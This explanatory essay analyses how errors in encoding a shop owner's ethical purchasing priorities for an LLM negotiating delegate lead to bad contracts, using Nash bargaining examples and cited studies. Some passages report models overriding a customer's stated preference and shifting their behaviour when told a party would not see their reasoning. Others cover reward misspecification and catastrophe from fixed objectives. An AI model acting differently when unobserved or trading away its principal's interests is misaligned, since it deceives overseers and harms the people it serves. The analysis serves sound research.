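The owner may also have several absolute commitments, such as those against forced labour and dumping dye in rivers, and a ranking has to put one above another. Baron and Leshner asked participants to imagine being president and having to cut one of two government programmes, which included enforcement of laws against sweatshops. When both programmes served values that a participant had called protected, participants gave one programme priority in 53% of cases and preferred to cut a little from both in 35%. A strict ranking can represent a priority for one programme, but not a preference for cutting a little from both.

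### A sentence keeps the meaning but not the force

The near-full contract has the same coverage whether the missing workshop is new or has turned inspectors away. A delegate built on a language model can use the supplier's explanation to treat the two cases differently, as the owner would. It can also recognise signs of forced labour that no designer listed in advance, such as confiscated passports or debts that workers can never repay. When a commitment has many exceptions and borderline cases, stating it in a sentence may preserve far more of what she meant than any set of numbers.

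It also leaves open whether her supply chain stops at the sewing workshops or goes back to the cotton farms, and whether she would accept a supplier's signed assurance in place of an inspection. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't determine which actions the user intended. A system that proceeds anyway has to make an assumption. Context can settle the meaning, for example if all the owner's previous contracts defined the supply chain the same way. If it doesn't, the delegate may adopt a reading that nobody chose.

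Even a clearly stated value may have little effect on what the delegate does. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied AI shoppers that operate websites through the ordinary visual interface. Shoppers given a value such as sustainability or tradition named it in their reasoning, looked for relevant products and described the trade-offs. Their final choices were less consistent and tended towards whatever was convenient and easy to justify, particularly when the page displayed discounts or promotional badges.

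These were purchases rather than negotiations, and a preference for sustainable goods is looser than a refusal to buy the products of forced labour, so the result may not apply here. If it does, the owner could read a record in which her delegate discusses forced labour at length and then takes the 20% discount. With a weight, the designer can at least calculate in advance how large a discount would lead the delegate to accept.

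### What fills the gap when an issue is left out

An issue the owner mentioned can still be lost in encoding. Suppose she also said that the supplier must not pass her orders to subcontractors without telling her, but the purchasing software has fields only for price, delivery and audit coverage. In a weighted sum, a missing issue has a weight of zero, so the delegate will give it up for any gain on another issue. In a list of limits, a missing issue has no limit, so any term is allowed. In a strict ranking, a missing issue can't even break a tie.

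A human purchasing agent would probably fill gaps in her instructions sensibly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when nobody could list every constraint, the law gives her implied authority to do what she can "reasonably understand" she is allowed to do. The paper also warns that software agents differ from human ones. A language model fills such gaps according to its training, as Imas and colleagues noted, and the dispositions it learned may not resemble its owner's.

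In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, AI shoppers with no stated values leaned towards frugality and conformity. They favoured low prices and treated star ratings and bestseller badges as reasons to buy. A similar delegate negotiating for the owner would make the mistake she fears most, treating a cheap and popular supplier as a good one.

"Values" may not be the right word for these tendencies. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changing prices, ratings, product order and wording shifted models' choices greatly and predictably. If removing a badge changes the choice, the model may be responding to the badge rather than respecting popular opinion in general. The distinction matters to the owner because she could correct a stable bias towards low prices with one instruction, but a supplier who writes the offers can keep adding new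 cues.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* also cites a comparison with 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which models working from prompts alone tended to make more purchases than the users had. A similar tendency to close deals would hurt an owner whose commitment sometimes requires refusing one.

A model's dispositions can also override a preference that the principal did state. In an early study, *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shopped for a customer who preferred an electric car, but the prompt also committed them to Shell's interests. GPT-4 bought the petrol car nearly every time. When GPT-3.5 was told that Shell would not see its explanation, it sided with the customer almost every time. Because the prompt supplied Shell's values as a substitute for training, the study shows more about how a model handles two parties with conflicting interests than about what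 it values by itself.

Their other case comes closer to showing the effect of trained values, although that prompt also mentioned OpenAI's ethical guidelines. A customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film and said he would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models always chose the comedy, and many people would approve. Such a disposition might protect the shop owner if it led a model to balk at forced labour that her instructions didn't mention. But both models are long out of date and neither experiment involved bargaining, so the results can't show how often a current delegate would balk.

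### Words or checkable limits?

The case for stating an ethical priority in words, rather than as weights and limits, is strongest when the principal can recognise a breach but can't define one in advance. In words, she can give her reasons, describe exceptions and avoid saying what she would accept in exchange for something she thinks shouldn't be traded. To set weights and limits, she has to settle questions she has not considered, and she can get them wrong even when everything she has said about the priority is true.

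Limits have the advantage that anyone can check them. A person or a simple program can count the inspected workshops in a contract and get the same answer whichever model negotiated it. The count also doesn't change if a supplier describes uninspected workshops as a routine transition. A delegate given a sentence to interpret has to decide whether to accept that description, and Li and Shi's argument that training disposes models to defer to whoever is talking to them gives some reason to worry that it would.

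Whether to give the delegate a strict limit or a description in words depends on how often good exceptions come up and how bad it is to allow a false one. With forced labour, a limit that is too strict means the owner misses a discount or uses a more expensive supplier for a season. A description that the delegate reads too generously can leave people working under coercion, and she can't make up for that with later savings. She therefore has good reason to accept some lost bargains and set limits for the few things she would refuse at any discount. Her preference for more frequent inspections, or for suppliers that treat workers well in ways no audit measures, is better left in words, perhaps with a weight where she is willing to make trade-offs.

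The limit can include exceptions she foresees. It might require every workshop to have been inspected within the past year, except those less than three months old with a visit booked. That would allow the near-full contract if the uninspected workshop is new and block it if the workshop has refused inspectors. But it would also allow a supplier that closes its workshops every three months and reopens them under new names.

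## How does an error in the specification become a bad agreement?

A misstated priority does harm only when the other side agrees to something because of it. The supplier has its own costs and limits, so the same mistake can ruin one contract and leave another unaffected. Working out which will happen requires predicting what two negotiators will agree to, given what each wants. The classic prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, which can be calculated by hand for the shop owner's contract. The numbers are illustrative, and the one experiment below uses assigned points, so the evidence here is about how bargaining works, not how people value audits.

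### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to get from an opportunity to cooperate. His solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

(owner's value − owner's no-deal value) × (supplier's value − supplier's no-deal value)

Multiplying the two sides' gains favours agreements that give something to both, because the product is close to zero if either gain is. Adding them doesn't protect both sides in this way. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) argues against choosing a compromise by adding the parties' rescaled values, partly because the result can leave someone worse off than with no compromise.

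In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, mostly from trades across issues, such as the one involving the pen.

Nash derived the product rule by listing conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proving that only this rule meets them all. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) restates the conditions. The agreement must be efficient, and two sides in identical positions must do equally well. The agreement must also stay the same if one side's values are expressed in different units, or if options that the parties would not have chosen are removed. Later economists modelled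 two sides who take turns making offers, and found that the outcome approaches Nash's as both sides become more patient.

Nash assumed that each bargainer "can accurately compare his desires for various things" and knows the other's tastes. A delegate with a wrong specification may compare accurately, but it is comparing desires its principal doesn't have.

### The shop contract with right and wrong weights

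Suppose the contract settles only two issues. The discount, x, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest on offer), and audits, y, run from 0 (no workshops inspected) to 1 (all of them). A contract is worth 0.3x + 0.7y to the owner, but because her instructions reversed the two priorities, the delegate uses 0.7x + 0.3y. Both concessions reduce the contract's value to the supplier equally, so that value is 1 − 0.5(x + y). If the negotiation ends without a deal, each side gets 0.

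Under the right weights, a full programme of audits adds 0.7 to the owner's gain and a full discount adds only 0.3, while each reduces the supplier's gain by 0.5. An efficient agreement therefore gives the owner all the audits before it gives her any discount. If she gets a fraction y of the audits and no discount, the product of gains is 0.7y × (1 − 0.5y), which rises until y reaches 1. The solution is full audits and no discount, because adding a discount to full audits would shrink the supplier's gain proportionally faster than it increased the owner's, and the product would fall.

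The delegate's calculation is the same with x and y swapped, so it agrees to a full discount and no audits.

| Contract | Delegate's score | Worth to the owner | Worth to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits, no discount | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full discount, no audits | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The delegate reports a score of 0.7, the same score a correctly instructed delegate would have reported for the right contract. But the owner actually gets only 0.3. The supplier gets 0.5 under either contract, so it gains nothing from the owner's loss of 0.4. The owner would have done better by splitting both issues down the middle.

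Even a correct no-deal value gives the owner little protection if the delegate compares it with a score calculated from the wrong weights. Suppose the other wholesaler's offer is worth 0.35 to her, and the delegate has this figure right. The same two agreements still result. The delegate compares 0.35 with its own score of 0.7 for the contract and signs, but the contract is worth 0.3 to her, so she would have been better off with no deal.

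Other bargaining rules lead to the same kind of loss. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a well-known alternative to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. In the original example, it gives the owner 0.58 with the right weights and 0.25 with the wrong ones. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) writes a weighted form of Nash's rule as the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to an exponent, so that one side can count for more. Here, the exponents would change how much the owner gets, but not which issue her delegate secures first.

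### When the size of the error matters

In this contract, a much smaller mistake than reversing two weights can do the same damage. When the no-deal outcome is worth 0, any audit weight above 0.5 leads to full audits and the owner loses nothing, while any weight below 0.5 leads to no audits and she loses 0.4. A delegate that uses 0.49 instead of the correct 0.7 therefore does as badly as one that uses 0.3.

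The threshold is at 0.5 because the two concessions cost the supplier the same. More generally, the delegate first secures whichever issue adds more to its score per unit of cost to the supplier. An error changes that order only if the supplier's cost ratio lies between the true and mistaken weight ratios. Here it does, because the owner weights audits to discount at 7 to 3, the delegate weights them at 3 to 7, and the supplier's costs are 1 to 1. A designer therefore can't tell from the owner's answers alone how precise a weight has to be, since the same instructions may be harmless with one supplier and lead to a bad agreement with another.

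The sudden jump also depends on the assumption that enough of one issue can make up for having none of the other. Suppose instead that a contract is worth x^0.3 × y^0.7 to the owner, so that she needs some of each. The supplier's value is the same as before. The Nash solution then always sets x + y = 1 and divides that total in proportion to the weights, so the correct contract has 0.7 of the possible audits and 0.3 of the possible discount. Errors now cost her gradually:

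| Audit weight the delegate uses | Loss if the issues can replace each other | Loss if she needs some of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 14% |
| 0.7 (correct) | none | none |
| 0.6 | none | 2% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 29% |
| 0 | 57% | 100% |

Small errors lose her little in the last column because, near the best contract, what she loses on one issue is almost exactly what she gains on the other. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Using 0.3 instead of 0.7 is four times as large an error as using 0.6, but the loss is about 13 times as large. If values really behave like this, it is worth a lot of effort to find out that a weight should not be 0.3, but not much to settle whether it should be 0.6 or 0.7.

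Real contracts probably fall between the two columns. Few people would accept any discount as a full substitute for inspections. But suppliers often offer a few fixed packages instead of a sliding scale. Even gradual values then produce jumps, because the delegate keeps choosing the same package until its weights cross a threshold and then switches to another.

When there is only one issue to settle, an error can move the agreement without wasting value. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over the tariff the country will charge on European goods. If the country's payoff rises in a straight line with the tariff and the Union's falls in a straight line, the Nash solution is halfway along the scale. Replacing the country's payoff with its square root moves the solution down to a third. If the square root were a mistake, it would leave the country worse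 off and the Union better off. In the shop contract, by contrast, the owner loses 0.4 and the supplier gains nothing. An ethical priority nearly always competes with something else, usually money, so errors about it can waste value.

Gupta and colleagues point out that such distortions can arise unintentionally when a designer fits a numerical utility to a person's comparisons, or writes a scoring rule by hand as a substitute for what the person wants. But multiplying all of a principal's values by the same number is harmless under Nash's rule, because only their proportions affect the agreement.

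The harm from an error also grows with the number of contracts. Liang and Xu note that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to negotiate with one by one, which multiplies systematic errors along with the gains. Random slips across a thousand negotiations will sometimes help the firm and sometimes hurt it, but a wrong weight pushes all thousand in the same direction.

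### Four errors and the agreements they produce

A wrong weight makes the delegate concede too much on an issue it undervalues, but the delegate still gives that issue some weight, which limits how much it concedes. Suppose the supplier has spare inspectors, so that full audits lower its payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.5. A delegate with the reversed weights now secures full audits, because the supplier loses little by granting them, and also gets about 0.69 of the possible discount. This contract is worth 0.91 to the owner. With the correct weights, the Nash solution would have been full audits and no discount, worth 0.7.

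The owner has benefited from the error. Her delegate treated the audits as a small gain, so it held out for a discount as well, as a bluffing negotiator might. Kıbrıs reports that under Nash's rule, a party can do better by deliberately misstating how strongly it feels about different outcomes, even if everyone knows the order in which it ranks them. The owner's good luck depends on the audits being cheap and on the supplier believing that the delegate's priorities are real.

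Omitting an issue is more dangerous than underweighting it, because even a low weight leads the delegate to ask for something the other side loses little by granting. If the specification leaves out audits, the delegate doesn't ask for them even when they would lower the supplier's payoff by only 0.1. It takes the full discount and no audits, so the owner gets 0.3 instead of the 0.91 she would have got with the reversed weights. If she needs both some discount and some audits, the contract is worthless to her.

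An omission can also be harmless. With the original costs and interchangeable issues, a specification that covered only audits, not the discount, would produce full audits and no discount, the same contract as the complete specification. The principal can safely leave out matters she would have conceded anyway. But as with weights, whether she would have conceded them depends partly on the supplier's costs, which she may not know.

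A wrong no-deal value affects the agreement in two ways. In Kıbrıs's definition, the Nash rule uses this value both as the floor below which a party refuses a deal and as the baseline for the gain to be multiplied. Suppose the delegate has the right weights but treats no deal as worth 0, when the owner has an offer from another wholesaler worth 0.6. The delegate settles for full audits and no discount, worth 0.7. With the correct value, it would also have held out for a third of the discount, for a total of 0.8. If the other wholesaler's offer were worth 0.75, the delegate would still sign the 0.7 contract, leaving the owner worse off than if it had walked away.

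Overstating the no-deal value can win better terms if the supplier believes it, but it can also end the talks. Suppose the owner's alternative is worth 0.35 to her, but the delegate values it at 0.75. If the supplier's best offer is full audits and no discount, which is worth 0.7 to her, the delegate rejects it and she is left with 0.35. This may be most likely when her alternative has become worse since she gave her instructions, for instance because the other wholesaler has raised its prices.

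Wrong weights can also distort the no-deal value, as they did when the delegate first rated the other wholesaler. If that wholesaler inspects half its workshops and gives no discount, its offer is worth 0.35 to the owner, but the reversed weights put it at only 0.15.

A designer who encodes an absolute limit as a weight can get a bad agreement even when the weight is right. The owner who needs some of each issue might also refuse any contract with less than 0.8 of the possible audits. A delegate with the correct weight of 0.7 but no limit would agree to audits of 0.7, which she would refuse. With the limit, the Nash solution is audits of 0.8 and a discount of about 0.28. The supplier would rather accept this than lose the sale, even though it gets 0.46 instead of 0.5. Its concession also makes the contract better for the owner, by her own formula, than the one without the limit.

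The other three errors cause losses that can be measured as a fraction of what the owner could have had, but a breached limit does not. Nash's theory requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Suppose C is a contract that relies on forced labour. If the owner would refuse any gamble that might lead to C, then no ordinary utility function represents her values, and "she lost 29%" has no meaning. However, Baron and Leshner's results suggest that her refusal may be less strict.

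### How the supplier ends up with what the delegate undervalues

Ordinary good bargaining can turn the delegate's mistake into a bad agreement, even if the supplier never notices the mistake. A supplier might offer two packages it values equally, one with audits and one with a discount, to see which the delegate prefers. The delegate mistakenly picks the discount. The supplier has no reason to doubt this choice, since many buyers care more about price, and it may believe it is being accommodating.

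Nash's barter example shows how an error can lead to a bad agreement without the other side knowing about it. Suppose Jack's pen belonged to his grandfather and is worth 12 to him, but his delegate works from Nash's table, which values it at 1. The delegate makes the same trade as before and records a gain of 5, but Jack has lost 6. Bill only accepted a pen he liked on the terms Jack's side asked for. He could see everything the delegate was working from, but he could not have learned of the mistake from it.

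The supplier often gains from the error. In the original example it was indifferent because both concessions reduced its payoff equally. Suppose instead that full audits reduce its payoff by 0.6 and the full discount reduces it by 0.4. The right weights then lead to five-sixths of the possible audits, worth 0.58 to the owner and 0.5 to the supplier. The reversed weights lead to the full discount without audits, worth 0.3 to the owner and 0.6 to the supplier. A supplier that dislikes audits will therefore tend to offer any buyer discounts instead, and those offers succeed most often with buyers whose delegates undervalue audits.

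*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) models parties who each deliberately announce false values to get a better deal. The result can be inefficient by their true values, as in the shop contract, but Kıbrıs proves that some equilibria of this game match the outcome of a competitive market based on the true values. This can happen because each party knows what it really wants and will change its announcement if another would serve it better. A delegate that sincerely relies on a wrong specification has no true values to check it against, so it has no reason to change course.

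The specification may also affect what the delegate thinks the supplier wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate 160 employment offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each side had a private, unambiguous table of points. The researchers then gave the transcripts to models playing an uninvolved reader with its own table of points, and asked what one of the negotiators wanted most. Only the reader's table changed between versions. When it matched the negotiator's, the models named the right priority 67% of the time, compared with 52% when the reader's priorities were the reverse.

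The transcript was identical, so the difference must come from the models projecting their own priorities onto the other party. If delegates also do this while negotiating, a delegate that has wrongly learned that price comes first may overestimate how much the supplier cares about price. It could then overlook the supplier with spare inspectors, who would have offered audits for almost nothing. Li and colleagues didn't test delegates with wrong specifications, so this is a guess. If it is right, an error in the prompt would also cause an error about the other side's priorities.

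### A theorem about what the specification leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theorem about the harm that can follow when a machine's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tell the system to optimise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. The designers are better off at first, but the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being until the designers are worse off than when they started.

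The model assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute, but that resources are limited and increasing any attribute uses some of them. It also assumes that each attribute has a minimum value, that the machine's objective rises whenever a mentioned attribute rises, and that the machine keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest possible one.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could still improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result is unsurprising and that the final state need not be bad, as with the owner who would have conceded the discount anyway.

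Their main theorem gives the condition under which the end state is certain to be bad. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if further increases in any one attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they use, and some technical requirements are also met. A machine given any incomplete objective will then end up at or below any chosen level of well-being, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete objective.

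The model contains no second party, so it doesn't obviously apply to bargaining. The supplier's willingness to sign can serve as the resource limit. In the shop contract, the supplier refuses if x + y exceeds 2, because it would then lose money, and raising either x or y brings that point closer. But the assumption that the machine reaches the highest score the limit allows fails in a negotiation. The delegate would score 1 if the supplier gave up everything, but it scores 0.7 at the Nash solution.

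Issues omitted from the specification fall to the minimum in any agreement that is efficient by the values the two sides negotiate from. Suppose a draft contract includes some audits, and the delegate gives audits no weight. Removing them would save the supplier money without making the contract worse by the delegate's count, so the draft isn't efficient. An efficient agreement would have no audits, however the two sides divided the savings. The delegate doesn't need to look for this trade, because the supplier knows what audits cost and can propose dropping them.

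The argument depends on the supplier gaining something by neglecting each omitted attribute. If the supplier also sells to a large brand that insists on inspections, it will keep inspecting its workshops whether or not the owner's contract mentions them, so the omission may do the owner no harm. Shared interests like this are the main way the other side protects a principal from her delegate's mistakes. But the supplier is acting in its own interests, and when an ethical priority needs a clause in the contract, it is often because the supplier would not otherwise honour it.

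The unlimited losses in the main theorem are harder to carry over. Audits can't fall below zero, and in the first version of the shop contract, the owner loses only 0.4 if they are left out. That version doesn't meet the theorem's condition either, because each unit of an issue is worth as much to her as the one before. The law and a supplier's standard terms also set minimums for many issues. The supplier's own limits don't protect the owner in this way, because they stop the delegate from taking too much, while her loss comes from what it gives away. The theorem is more useful as a warning about matters that no term in the contract covers, such as how a subcontractor treats its workers, where the worst outcome is far worse than a missing inspection.

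Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, so that a higher score on a suitably chosen objective means a real improvement. In a contract renewal, that would mean keeping last year's audit clause unless the owner has mentioned it. They admit this is hard with a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. Each revision should name the attributes she cares about most at that point, and the machine must not waste resources or change too much before the next one.

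Whether an omitted issue disappears from the contract also depends on whether the delegates find efficient agreements, which they have rarely done so far. The models that Li and colleagues tested reached agreement in 96% of negotiations, but only 0.7% of those agreements were efficient, no better than the 1.1% expected from picking at random among the packages both sides would accept. Each scenario also included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, and the models missed that outcome in 77% of their agreements. Such delegates could leave some audits in a contract only because neither side found a trade that would remove them.

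## Does a more skilled negotiator make the error better or worse?

Negotiators create value when they increase the two sides' total gain over having no deal, and they claim value when they take a larger share of that total. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on both, using business-school exercises in which every possible agreement has a fixed payoff. A principal normally wants a delegate that does both well. But if the delegate's specification of her values is wrong, skill at claiming value tends to help her, while skill at creating it can hurt her.

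### Claiming more and trading better

In the basic shop contract, the delegate has the owner's weights reversed, at 0.7 for the discount and 0.3 for audits. The table shows its results at different skill levels.

| What the delegate does | Contract | Delegate's score | Worth to the owner | Worth to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits each issue evenly | Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds the trade | Full discount, no audits | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
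| Claims more without trading | 0.7 of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Finds the trade and claims more | Full discount, 0.4 of the audits | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

Finding the trade leaves the owner 0.2 worse off than an even split would. Among contracts that leave the supplier with 0.5, any gain in the delegate's score lowers the owner's by the same amount. Claiming more helps her because a larger share of any issue raises both her score and the delegate's, even though the two scores weight the issues differently. The delegates in the second and third rows would each report a score of 0.7, but one contract is worth 0.3 to her and the other 0.7.

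A delegate that is good at claiming value can partly make up for its own bad trade. Once it has the full discount, it asks for audits too, since they still have some weight in its score. A correctly instructed delegate that pushed the supplier's value down to 0.3 would have got the owner 0.82, so the error reduces her value by 0.24 instead of 0.4. If the delegate could push the supplier all the way to its no-deal value, it would win both issues in full and the error would make no difference. But it has to win about 29% of the audits before the owner gets the 0.5 she would have had from an even split.

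Claiming doesn't help if the specification omits audits. After winning the full discount, the delegate has nothing more to ask for, and the owner stays at 0.3. She might also dislike how a hard bargain affects other people. A supplier that earns less from the contract may spend less on the workers whose conditions she wanted to protect, and her formula doesn't count that.

Some ways of creating value are safe even when the delegate's weights are wrong. If the owner and the supplier would both prefer delivery in March, the delegate only has to know which month she prefers, not how much she cares about the date. A trade between two issues that the delegate weights correctly also helps her. Skill becomes harmful when the delegate uses it to trade away something the specification undervalues.

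### Competence in pursuit of a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar pattern outside negotiation. It considers a machine that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, where the score only approximates what its designer wants. An untrained robot moving at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to achieve that objective. The paper sets out conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the machine is capable enough. Under the same conditions, limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

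An even split in the shop contract is a little like the robot that falls over. It doesn't reflect the owner's priorities, but it also can't systematically sacrifice one of them. The stakes are much smaller, because the contract has few terms and the supplier must agree to them.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports the pattern in experiments on programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to increase a numerical reward. The researchers gave the programs a flawed reward and tracked the true one separately. Larger models earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, and then the true one fell. Some of the declines were sudden, like the change in the shop contract when the audit weight crosses 0.5. These programs were not negotiating, and the paper notes that a larger model isn't always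 a more capable one.

### The delegates' game and the principals' game

Sourbut and colleagues provide a way to analyse skill and wrong values together when both sides use delegates. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car scores the motorway at 6 and the beach road at 2, less a congestion penalty if both pick the same route. These scores define the "agent game". The passengers may care more about the scenery, and their payoffs from the same choices define the "principal game". Only the cars can act, and they choose routes by their own scores, but those choices also determine the passengers' payoffs. The paper writes u for a delegate's utility function and û for its principal's.

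To measure how well a delegate is aligned with its principal, the paper shifts the two functions to a common centre, scales them to the same size, and takes the distance between them:

alignment = 1 − ½ × distance between û and u

Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. If we use the averages and ordinary geometric distance from the paper's experiments, and count all combinations of discount and audits equally, the shop owner and her delegate have an alignment of about 0.63.

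That figure is fairly high because it covers every contract, including the one with everything, which the owner and her delegate both like best, and the one with nothing, which both like least. If it covered only the contracts that leave the supplier with 0.5, their alignment would be 0. Claiming moves the contract in a direction they both favour, whereas trading moves it along a line on which their preferences are opposed. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately count all outcomes, because counting only the likely ones would mix up what a delegate wants with how capable it is.

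The owner therefore can't tell from the alignment figure how much she will lose from an error. A delegate that gives audits a weight of 0.49 and one that gives them all the weight both have an alignment of about 0.80. The first signs a contract without audits, and the owner loses 57% of what she could have had, while the second signs the same contract that a correctly instructed delegate would.

The paper's main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best average available to them. Leaving out constants and a correction for delegates that weigh the two sides differently from their principals, it reads:

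shortfall ≤ misalignment + individual mistakes + failures to cooperate

The misalignment term adds up both delegates' misalignment, giving more weight to the delegate whose principal's payoffs vary more. Greater skill shrinks the other two terms but not this one, so it lowers the maximum possible loss. The actual loss can still rise within that limit. When the shop's two delegates move from an even split to the full discount, their own average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the highest possible, while their principals' average falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the lowest of any contract they could sign. The whole loss comes from one delegate's wrong specification, since the supplier's delegate has the right values.

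Sourbut and colleagues also tested the theory on randomly generated games, typically with about ten outcomes. They varied alignment or capability while keeping the other measures at 0.9, and averaged the results over 25 games at each step. The principals did better when any of the measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with other fixed values, though the theorem's limits became looser. Skill probably helped because most of the delegates' preferences were nearly right and the remaining differences were scattered at random. But in the shop contract, the difference concerns the very terms being traded. The pattern also can't hold at an alignment of 0, where a more capable delegate is better at getting what its principal least wants.

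If both delegates are wrong about their principals' values, both principals can lose. For the supplier with spare inspectors, full audits reduce a contract's value by only 0.1. Even with reversed weights, the owner's delegate won a contract worth 0.91 to her and 0.56 to the supplier. If the supplier's delegate also works from an old figure of 0.5 for that reduction, the two delegates agree on a full discount and no audits, which is worth 0.3 to the owner and 0.5 to the supplier. Both delegates report an efficient agreement, but both principals would have preferred the first contract.

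Two errors can also partly cancel. Suppose full audits and a full discount each cost the supplier 0.5, but its delegate believes they cost 0.2 and 0.8, so it gives up audits easily and resists the discount. Under the delegates' values, the Nash solution is full audits and about 0.29 of the discount. That is worth 0.79 to the owner, more than she would have got if both specifications had been right, and it leaves the supplier with only 0.36. The theorem adds the two errors because it must hold in the worst case.

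### When an imperfect delegate is still worth using

An owner deciding whether to use a delegate has to compare its results with what she would achieve herself. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, base this comparison on how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what options it has (its reach).

They first ask when she should be willing to hand over every decision. For each decision, she would have to expect the delegate's choice to be at least as good, by her own values, as anything she could choose herself. If she and the delegate have the same values, she must trust its beliefs completely. For example, if she learned that it expected a profit of at least $1,000, she would have to expect that too.

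The requirement is stricter if their values may differ. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the delegate must prefer it too. This is because "every decision" includes a choice between any two options, so if she and the delegate rank even one pair differently, she should have kept that choice for herself. For the shop owner, it is the choice between full audits and a full discount. The proof makes technical assumptions about the range of options and treats both parties as maximisers of expected utility, which language models may not be.

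A principal can tolerate much more disagreement if she delegates only some decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a principal will be offered a bet on rain and thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her delegate will estimate 60% if it will rain and 40% if it won't. She knows that the delegate is too cautious, so hearing either estimate would make her certain about the weather, and she would then accept some bets that it turns down. She should still let it decide on any bet about rain, because it never does worse than she would have done without its information.

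However, better information does not always outweigh different values. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so her expected gain from opening it is 2. Bob learns one number that the box doesn't contain, but before deciding, he either adds 4 to every outcome or subtracts 3 from every outcome, with equal probability. If Alice lets him choose, her expected gain is about 1.92, so she does slightly better by opening the box herself.

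A delegate that is otherwise no better than its principal can still be worth using if it has access to more options. Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from those three plus two more, both good. If each available box is equally likely to be chosen, Alice expects 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through Bob. She should use him even if he keeps up to 1.23 for himself, which is a form of misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues add that even a delegate trying to minimise her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than her best.

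This matters for purchasing because a delegate can approach many more suppliers than a shop owner has time for. Suppose the owner can negotiate only with her usual supplier, where she would get full audits and no discount, worth 0.7 to her. Her delegate, with its reversed weights, also finds the supplier with spare inspectors. It scores that supplier's contract at 0.78 and the one it would reach with the usual supplier at 0.7, so it picks the new supplier, and the owner gets 0.91. She does better than if she had negotiated for herself, even though the delegate has her values wrong. But a wide search could also find a supplier that never admits inspectors and offers a far deeper discount. The delegate would prefer that supplier, and the owner would be worse off than if she had stayed with her usual one.

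### How closely language models follow their specification

These calculations assume that delegates bargain exactly according to their weights, but language models often don't. The evidence comes from experiments with assigned payoffs, which measure how faithfully models pursue points rather than ethical priorities.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, with randomly drawn weights on those terms for each side. In 123 sales of a sedan, the first price anyone proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weights the buyer and seller placed on price predicted it only weakly. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. On average, their prices differed by less than $1,000 from those in sales where the buyer gave way.

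Part of this looseness may come from the prompts, which sorted each side's preferences into "critical", "important" and "flexible" without listing the weights, so two sellers with somewhat different weights could get the same instructions. The prompts also told the models that making a deal was important. But the missing weights don't explain why the sellers failed to ask for anything in return, because the prompts explicitly told them to ask. The researchers also tried having the models state what they would give and what they wanted before each offer. This brought the contracts no closer to efficiency, and among pairs that knew each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The models were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

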